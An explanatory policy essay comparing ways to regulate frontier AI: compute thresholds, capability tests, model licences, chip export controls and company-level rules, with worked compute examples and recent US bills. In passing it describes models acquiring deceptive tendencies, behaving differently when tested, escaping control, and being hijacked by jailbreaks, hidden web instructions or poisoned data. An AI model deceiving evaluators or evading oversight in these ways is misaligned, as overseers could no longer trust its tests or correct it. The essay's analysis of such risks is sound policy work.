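# Regulating AI capabilities versus regulating the people who build them

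## What a rule on AI can be aimed at

Governments use laws, licences and orders to try to stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. The harms people fear most include cyberattacks, biological weapons built with an AI system's help, and systems that escape their makers' control. A government can direct its rules at the technology, meaning the chips, the training and the abilities of the finished system, or at the companies, executives and engineers who build it.

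Many proposals regulate both the technology and the people who build it. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Many of those bills concern biased hiring software or fake videos. But the debate over whether to regulate the technology or the people is mostly about frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the most capable general-purpose models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier developers,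 the companies that build these models, in the United States.

### From chip to user

Building a frontier model requires specialised chips, which very few companies can supply. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, NVIDIA has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells all the machines that print their finest circuits. Developers either own their chips or rent time on them from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. For data, developers and their contractors gather text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates, and sometimes filter out dangerous knowledge.

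Training turns the data into a model, which is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. The developer's computers give the network an example, such as a sentence with its last word missing, and compare its prediction with the right answer. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure the size of the job as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

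Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Nobody wrote down how the model should behave, which makes an inspector's job difficult. Hadfield explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that a programmer writes the rules of ordinary software and can trace a failure back to the code. Nobody can yet do this with a trained model. Hadfield gives the example of a model that was trained further on insecure computer code. It produced more insecure code, as expected, but it also advised hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse.

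After training a raw model, developers usually put it through a second stage, post-training, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They then build a system around the model, with components such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. The European Union's AI Act treats a model as one component of a system. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls the distinction between models and systems somewhat artificial, but it matters because a rule that covers only models can miss a danger that comes from the tools around them.

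Then the developer releases the model or keeps it for internal use. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its servers, so it can watch for abuse and cut people off. With an open-weight model, it publishes the weights for anyone to download. The essay *Responsibility follows control* points out that blocking a release is therefore a different task for each kind of model. A government can order the provider of a closed model to stop offering access, but it must stop the developer of an open-weight model before the weights are published, because no order can recall them afterward.

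After a model is released, the chain continues with the businesses that build products on it, the platforms where those products act (such as a shop that sells chemicals or a social network) and finally the users. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the whole chain into seven stages, one of which is model developers. A rule aimed at that stage can bind the firm, its officers or its technical staff.

| Target | Example of a rule | Who describes it |
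|---|---|---|
| Chip | Export controls on advanced AI chips | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Training run | A government licence before any run above a set size | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Model | Entry in a national register before deployment | Hadfield |
| Company | A risk management protocol for the firm's activities | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| Executive | A chief risk officer who reports to the board | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
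| Engineer | Security clearance and formal training, as at nuclear plants | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| User | A ban on sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent | Curl and Rozenshtein |

Rules on chips are comparatively easy to enforce but blunt. An export ban delays medical research as much as weapons work, because nobody at the point of sale knows what the chip will compute. A rule on users can target the harmful act itself, but enforcing it requires monitoring an enormous number of users. The targets also overlap. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and sells the finished product, so a rule on any of those roles applies to the same company.

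### Triggers and duties

Every rule has a trigger, the fact that brings someone under it, and a duty, what that person must then do. The trigger can be a property of a machine while the duty falls on a person. In the United States, for example, anyone who drives a truck above a certain weight needs a commercial licence.

Much of the disagreement over "regulating models" and "regulating companies" comes from looking only at what triggers a rule or only at what it requires. A compute threshold applies a law above a certain amount of training compute, but a company still has to carry out the law's duties, such as filing a safety plan, and pay any fines. A rule on companies can require them to test their models. "Capabilities versus people" is therefore a difference of emphasis, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper contains an example of each of the four possible combinations.

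California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, focused on the model in both its trigger and the duty it imposed. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to submit a plan for testing the model and for reducing the risk of mass casualties or of more than $500 million in damage. A law could instead use the same trigger to regulate the whole firm. Any developer that had trained a single model of that size would then face rules on how it guards its research secrets and watches for insiders, people with authorised access who might steal, leak or sabotage.

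The trigger can instead be a fact about the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a law for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The law might impose a duty about the developer's models, such as publishing an up-to-date account of how each one should behave, or about its organisation, such as appointing the chief risk officer in the table. They prefer company triggers and call this approach entity-based regulation.

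Enforcement against a company's misconduct can also target its technology. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, reached a settlement with Everalbum, a company that had obtained users' photographs by deception. The settlement required Everalbum to destroy the algorithms it had trained on the photographs, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein cite the case.

Lawmakers seem closer to agreement on which duties to impose than on what should trigger them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting model weights, and that many require incident reports (within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act). The same rules differ on what to govern. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists several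 possible bases for a definition, including technical inputs, measured capabilities and the setting in which people use the model.

Governments have three main ways to regulate the people and companies that build AI. Licensing requires official permission to do the work and, as Hadfield notes of law and medicine, lets the state punish bad practice by revoking that permission. A licence can cover an AI business or an individual practitioner, while a model licence permits the release of a model and so belongs with rules on technology. Liability makes a company or person pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand. Personnel restrictions control who has access to sensitive work, through background checks, continued monitoring or limits by nationality.

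### The case for regulating only uses

Some people want the law to punish harmful uses of AI and otherwise leave models and their developers alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that if someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. He adds that laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade already apply to people who use AI, and that rules on development would burden start-ups most. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in such start-ups, so he has a stake in the answer. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose argument Willison (2024) reproduced, similarly argues that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If the law holds the maker liable anyway, he says, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such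 tools.

The best argument on this side is that model weights are easy to copy. In mid-2026 The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* put China's top models only months behind America's and noted that most are open-weight. Z.ai's GLM 5.2, one of these models, already matched the best of the previous American generation. No rule on American developers can reach a criminal who has downloaded such a model, while a law against what he does with it still applies to him. That is true, but Curl and Rozenshtein observe that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction, and many of the people most likely to misuse AI are anonymous or abroad.

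The main reply is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples. During training, a model may acquire a tendency to deceive that its eventual users will have little chance of noticing. A foreign government may steal a research secret from a careless developer. An employee may sabotage the firm's safety systems. None of these cases involves a customer whose conduct the law could regulate. Hadfield adds that governments regulate electricity itself as well as the appliances that run on it. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, developers should be required to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish a model's weights.

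Use-based rules can also be burdensome. In early 2025, Texas legislators considered House Bill 1709, which would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system with a material effect on, among other things, a person's access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a small business might have had to write both before advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. The hammer comparison works well for fraud and fake images but much less well for dangers inside the laboratory, and the case for regulating models or developers rests mainly on such dangers.

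### Effectiveness and legitimacy

A rule can fail because it does not work, or because the government should not have imposed it in that way. An effective rule addresses the danger, resists evasion and does enough good to justify its burden. Effectiveness depends heavily on whether anyone can observe compliance. An official can check whether a chip shipment crossed a border far more easily than whether a company's safety practices match its promises. Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research which finds that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI rules in 2023, warn of evasion with an example from banking. US institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers have responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones.

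A rule's legitimacy depends on whether it rests on law, applies known standards, allows appeal, treats people equally and respects speech. Speech is relevant because code, data and research papers are all information, and the US Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and spreading information is speech.

The two standards can conflict. Cloud providers are a very effective instrument because they can cut off a customer at once, but Curl and Rozenshtein worry that officials would, for the same reason, use them against companies the governing party dislikes. The Economist made a similar complaint about the US order of June 2026 that at first barred only non-Americans from Anthropic's model Fable, saying the government seemed to be making up the rules as it went along.

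### Why look at encryption, medicine and nuclear security

Rules on frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, so the better evidence comes from fields where governments have tried the same kinds of rules for decades. Encryption, the mathematics of scrambling messages, is the closest precedent for controlling a technique. The United States long required permission to export strong encryption software, which copies as easily as model weights do. But a single programmer can write an encryption program, and it runs on an ordinary computer. Creating a frontier model takes a warehouse of scarce chips, which gives governments a physical point of control they never had over encryption.

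Medicine is the obvious comparison for licensing individual AI developers, and people already use it in debates about AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can anticipate every tool and setting an AI system will meet, and that regulators should borrow from the rules for driving and practising medicine. That proposal puts the AI system in the doctor's place, whereas a licence for developers would put the engineer there. The comparison is weakest on knowledge, because medicine has stronger scientific foundations than AI, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and the science of evaluating AI is still immature. A medical board has a fair idea of what a competent doctor should know, but it is much less clear what an examiner would ask an AI engineer.

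Nuclear security is relevant to the insider problem. Nuclear plants operate under site licences, continuous inspection and strict personnel clearances, and Ball and Ramakrishnan place this regime at the demanding end of what governments could ask of AI laboratories. AI differs in that a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, whereas stolen uranium leaves a gap in the inventory.

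## The case for regulating models and computing power

Supporters of regulating the technology argue that danger comes from what a model can do, whoever built it. A model that can break into a power company's network is equally useful to a criminal whether careful or careless people trained it. They conclude that the law should identify models by their dangerous abilities or, where nobody can measure those directly, by a figure that rises with them. Training compute is the figure with the most support. Anderljung and colleagues were among the few to suggest compute thresholds in 2023, and Heim and Koessler worked out the argument in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

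### Why count operations?

Scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by comparing models of different sizes, link compute to ability. As training compute goes up, a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts text) goes down along a fairly smooth curve, and lower loss tends to bring better performance on other tasks. Heim and Koessler connect performance with risk. Attackers as well as defenders can use a skill such as automated hacking, and a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend can do more damage if it is more able. People also use a better model more widely and rely on it more, so its mistakes do more harm.

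This case depends on regulators being able to measure compute, which is fairly easy. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes at least 53,000 chip-weeks, or some 4,400 A100s running at full speed for twelve weeks, and 10^26 takes ten times as many. Somebody has to own or rent those chips, and only a few companies supply them. A cloud provider can check a customer's reported compute against its own usage records without learning how the model works.

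A compute threshold also lets a government act early. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins, so the government can ask about security before there are any weights to steal or publish, whereas the model's abilities cannot be tested until the model exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford enough compute to cross it.

Heim and Koessler also think compute thresholds are hard to evade. In Toner and Fist's banking example, customers can split $30,000 into four deposits to stay under a reporting threshold and still have $30,000. But a developer who cuts a training run to a quarter of its size generally gets a weaker, and so less risky, model.

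### The thresholds

Legislators and officials have mostly settled on two numbers, with a much lower one for biology.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Notify the government, report on the security of the weights, share the results of adversarial tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
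| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | As above | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Assess risks, adopt safeguards, undergo outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |

The biology threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one because a model of DNA or protein sequences can be small and still help someone design a pathogen. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold by its own decision. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the Commission can also adjust the threshold as technology changes.

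California's legislators tried to write a moving standard into the bill itself. A draft of May 2024 would have covered any model that could match, on common benchmarks, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped this comparison and required a state agency to revise the computing threshold from 2027. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on chosen data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. According to California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have gone beyond reporting by banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and creating a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development.

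When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's trigger for regulation. He wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to evaluate "the system's actual risks". Later federal bills still used the 10^26 figure, including a 2025 bill covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* and the July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

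At the end of December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and no known model above 10^26. The general threshold in order 14110 therefore covered no known model while the order was in force. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, which would make the largest runs ten times bigger in roughly 20 months. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2024 and kept up that pace would use 8 × 10^26 in late 2026. Leading models have almost certainly passed the American threshold by now, and the EU threshold must cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute because developers rarely publish it.

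### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, or weights, on 20 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Engineers estimate the compute by multiplying those two numbers together and then by six. They use six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the learning algorithm works out how to adjust it.

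6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well over the EU threshold and at about a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The developer then uses another 8 × 10^25 FLOP on two further jobs. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic reward strengthens whatever led to success. The other is generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. The total comes to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, so whether the model crosses the American threshold depends on which of these computations the law counts.

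A recital to the EU AI Act counts everything that enhances the model before deployment, including synthetic data and fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos could not tell whether fine-tuning counted under Executive Order 14110. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause would have applied only if the starting model was already covered, and this starting model, at 2.4 × 10^25, was not. A court might have had to decide whether the later work was simply part of "training". The July FRONTIER Act counts both the original run and later substantial changes, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

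Heim and Koessler would not count the compute used after the main training run. They argue that scaling laws describe the main run, so there is no evidence for a threshold that includes the later stages. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Measuring it is also impractical, since many different businesses may fine-tune the same model many times. Excluding the later stages was reasonable in 2024, but in the example they use more than three times as much compute as the main run, so most of the compute would go uncounted.

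Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise: counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose this figure because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 per cent once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent. The gain is small, and they warn that such estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose. But whatever its exact level, the cut-off is practical because it exempts the thousands of businesses that adjust a model slightly and still covers a developer that does most of its training after the official run has ended.

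### Where compute misleads

The bigger problem is that developers have learned to get more ability out of the same training compute. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds would soon go out of date. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to keep their models below it, which doesn't necessarily make the models less dangerous.

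Distillation is probably the clearest case. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student gets much of the benefit of the teacher's training, but a threshold counts only the compute used to train the student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. At that rate, a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26, yet fall well below the American threshold. They suggest that regulators multiply the student's figure to account for this. They also estimate that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, instead of starting again, saves a further 20 to 76 per cent.

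The teacher model may also belong to another developer. A rival can send a closed model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, and no threshold on the rival's training run would reveal where the new model's ability came from. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 to help laboratories share information about such attacks by foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026).

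Compute at the time of use is even harder to fit into a threshold. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, both early reasoning models, were smaller and cheaper than the company's main models but still did well at mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish their training compute, so outsiders can't say exactly where they fell relative to a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per answer can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

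Using extra computing on each request is of limited help to someone who wants to do harm, since he has to pay for it every time. A criminal who needs one working attack on one bank might be able to afford it, but doing the same to thousands of targets would be expensive.

Better training methods also make a threshold less effective, even if nobody is trying to avoid it, because with each improvement 10^26 FLOP produces a stronger model than it did when legislators chose the number. Heim and Koessler accepted this but expected the change to be gradual, though even gradual changes accumulate.

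There are also reasons to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that as chips get cheaper and methods improve, more and more small developers will cross any fixed threshold, which makes the rule more burdensome and oversight more expensive. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, and defences may improve. Regulators therefore have to keep revising the threshold without being sure whether to raise or lower it.

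### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler respond to most of this by arguing that regulators should use compute only to select which models get a closer look. They call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Crossing a threshold should therefore oblige a developer to tell the government about the model and test it, and the precautions required should depend on the test results. A law might also impose some precautions at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think both Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act mostly used compute this way.

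They would give Newsom much the same answer. Everyone would like to regulate by actual risk, but someone has to decide early which of the many thousands of models deserve an expensive assessment. Risk estimates, test results and user numbers all come too late or cost too much to guide that decision.

This argument is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since a developer whose model is caught by the filter loses only some time and money on tests. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody tests a model that the filter doesn't select. Distillation and heavy use of compute at the time of answering produce such models. The Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP is a partial remedy, but officials must first hear about the model. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with other measures, such as the number of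 users. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the trigger on the developer's research spending.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is based on a test result instead of a count of operations. Testers choose a dangerous task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, give the model the tools it would need, and record how often it succeeds. A model that succeeds often enough is legally classed as dangerous however little compute went into it, so a distilled model is held to the same standard as any other.

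The US government adopted a threshold of this kind on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed executive order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the version he signed was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). A different legal instrument restricted Anthropic's model Fable in June.

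Almost everything that follows is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from this early, limited release, not from the public release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also addresses how AI is used, by telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who breaks into computers with its help.

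The government had tested models before. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting. The paper describes the new order as part of a shift from safety, including whether AI systems act on human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

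The order's trigger is more effective than a compute threshold in one respect, because it measures a danger directly. But it measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a pathogen. The government can also hardly classify a model it has never tested, so a developer that doesn't offer its model for testing may avoid the designation.

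A secret threshold raises a problem of legitimacy. Developers can't look up the NSA's threshold, whereas anyone can work out whether a training run will pass 10^25 FLOP. Under the Federal Register text, officials share assessments only "as appropriate". That text also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. The secrecy has a fair reason, since a published test would give developers something to train for and show attackers what worries the government. It does limited harm while the process stays voluntary, but it would be much harder to defend if officials could use the same test to stop a release.

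### What tests can miss

A test covers only the abilities that somebody thought to look for. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a proposal in Congress, would require federal tests to check whether a model can carry out AI research by itself. It would also let evaluators ask developers how much of their own research AI already does without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This second provision shows the limits of testing models, because the answer is in the company's records and questioning the model would not reveal it.

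Models can also improve after they are tested. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model might fail at a dangerous task in the government's laboratory and manage it six months later, once someone has given it better tools. If the developer has published the weights by then, the model can't be withdrawn. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model could behave differently when tested and pass without being safe.

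The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models would therefore go ahead before it had finished evaluating them. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

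### A licence for each model

A model licence reverses that default by making the developer wait for government approval. A 2023 proposal from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal was closer to a company licence. It would have required companies to register with an independent body before developing models such as GPT-4, and made their licences depend on testing and risk management.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would license AI models by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake. He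 also praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

Two rival bills would, like MONITOR, create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would also use outside verifiers but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from members of both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in this field. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the Senate draft that Stan described in September would have overridden state AI laws.

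It matters whether a licence covers internal use, because a developer that needs one only for release can run an unlicensed model in its own offices for months, with access to the company's code and research. A release licence protects the public from a product, but it does little about some of the worst dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, which would arise during internal use.

Under a licensing system like MONITOR, a slow evaluator would also hold back a safe model, along with any good it might do for hospitals or people defending computer networks. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the same delay would instead allow a dangerous model to be released. Which error is worse depends on how dangerous the next model is, which the evaluator is supposed to find out.

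Officials could also abuse a power to refuse by favouring one company or punishing another. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. These safeguards would answer much of the objection about legitimacy. They would work far better with a published standard than with a classified one, because a judge needs something to compare the decision with.

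The Trump administration's position has become unclear. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry at the end of September, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Yet by December a White House body had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and Hashim and colleagues thought MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If they are right, the choice is less about whether to have licensing than about whether to put it in statute.

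### Controlling the chips

Export controls on chips are meant for developers that the government cannot reach with the rules described so far. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, on the theory that a laboratory without enough chips cannot train a frontier model, whatever its engineers know. Chips suit this kind of rule because they are physical goods that cannot be sent electronically, and a serious training run needs thousands of them.

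The controls soon ran into a familiar problem, which is that companies can design products to fall just below a threshold. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with one another above a set speed. Nvidia responded, openly and legally, with the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections that it could sell to China without a licence. The Commerce Department closed the gap a year later by dropping the test of connection speed, but until then Chinese developers could buy chips nearly as useful as the ones the government had meant to deny them.

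Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper part of that range would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, if a single developer could gather the chips in one place and keep them running. At the lower end, smuggling would weaken the policy only slightly.

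The biggest current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through the company. Huang said he had not known of any. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. The inquiry is at an early stage. The Commerce Secretary is due to testify on 17 December, and lawmakers are discussing subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

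Chip controls may still be useful even if the worst accusations prove true, because a developer that has to buy through intermediaries probably pays more, waits longer and gets less help from the manufacturer. China's best models were still months behind America's in mid-2026, although nobody knows how much of that gap is due to the controls. But the case casts doubt on the idea that a rule on hardware can avoid judgements about people. An export official can read a chip's speed off its specification, but to know where the chip will end up, somebody has to find out who owns the buyer, visit the data centre and count the chips there.

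## The case for regulating the companies

Export officials already look beyond the hardware to companies when they have to find out who owns a chip buyer. Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, think the law on frontier AI should start with the company. They argue that the danger depends on how a company combines, uses and guards its models, so a law aimed at one model at a time will miss much of it.

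### What a rule on models leaves out

Suppose a developer owns two models. One is a capable agent that can carry out long tasks by itself but knows nothing dangerous about biology. The other is much weaker but has learned some unpublished facts about making pathogens. A tester who examined each model separately might pass both. The danger comes from connecting them, and only someone who looks at the whole company would know that both exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them took much compute to train.

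Methods also change faster than statutes. A developer might use a model that the law covers to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that needs too little compute for the law to cover it. Legislators could decide to cover the successor anyway, but they would then have to decide whether to cover the successor's successor, and designs that people and models discovered together.

A capability threshold avoids that problem but gives companies a reason not to test their models for dangerous capabilities, because the law applies to a company only once someone shows that its model has them. This may be the paper's best point, because the public relies heavily on developers' own tests to learn about these dangers. A company that the law covers regardless of what its models can do has much less to lose by testing.

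Other dangers arise inside the company before any release, such as the stolen research secrets and sabotaged safety systems described earlier. The paper adds that a company might quietly abolish the internal body meant to guard against them. A company might also use an untrustworthy model to monitor its security or train its next model, so that one flaw spreads to everything it builds. In July 2025 that last danger was mostly a worry about the future. By November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) could cite evidence from both Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was speeding up the companies' own research. Some people expected recursive self-improvement, when an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself, as early as the following summer.

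A rule on companies also makes it less important to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models and give them new tools, and a law that demands a safety report for each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as a large gain, but the company could no longer avoid reporting by calling its latest system an update.

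### A trigger of $1 billion

Their sample law defines two terms. "Covered" research and development is any activity intended to train advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across many kinds of task. A "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending covers rich newcomers, which would otherwise have a year free of regulation.

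Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another figure, count only spending on computing, or require a company to meet two tests. They expect any version to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. That seems right, although a spending trigger would also become outdated. As investment grows, more companies will pass $1 billion, while cheaper methods may let a strong developer stay below it.

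The paper compares AI with banking and insurance, where American regulators often supervise the whole company and apply stricter rules to larger ones. Drug regulators mostly approve one product at a time. This suits drugs because they take years to develop and because what a manufacturer does later usually doesn't make the pills it has already shipped more dangerous. A bank's products, however, can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run.

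AI services resemble the bank's products more than the pill. Hundreds of millions of people may use the same system, and new ways to attack it keep appearing. Users find prompts that get around its safeguards, web pages carry hidden instructions that hijack it, and someone may have planted malicious text in its training data. A model that passed every test in March can therefore be unsafe in June. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and conclude that safety requires continuous monitoring of the company that runs the model.

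### The state laws

State legislators have combined the two kinds of trigger. California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law does not mention synthetic data, so lawyers could still argue over the model in the earlier worked example. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and large developers have heavier duties.

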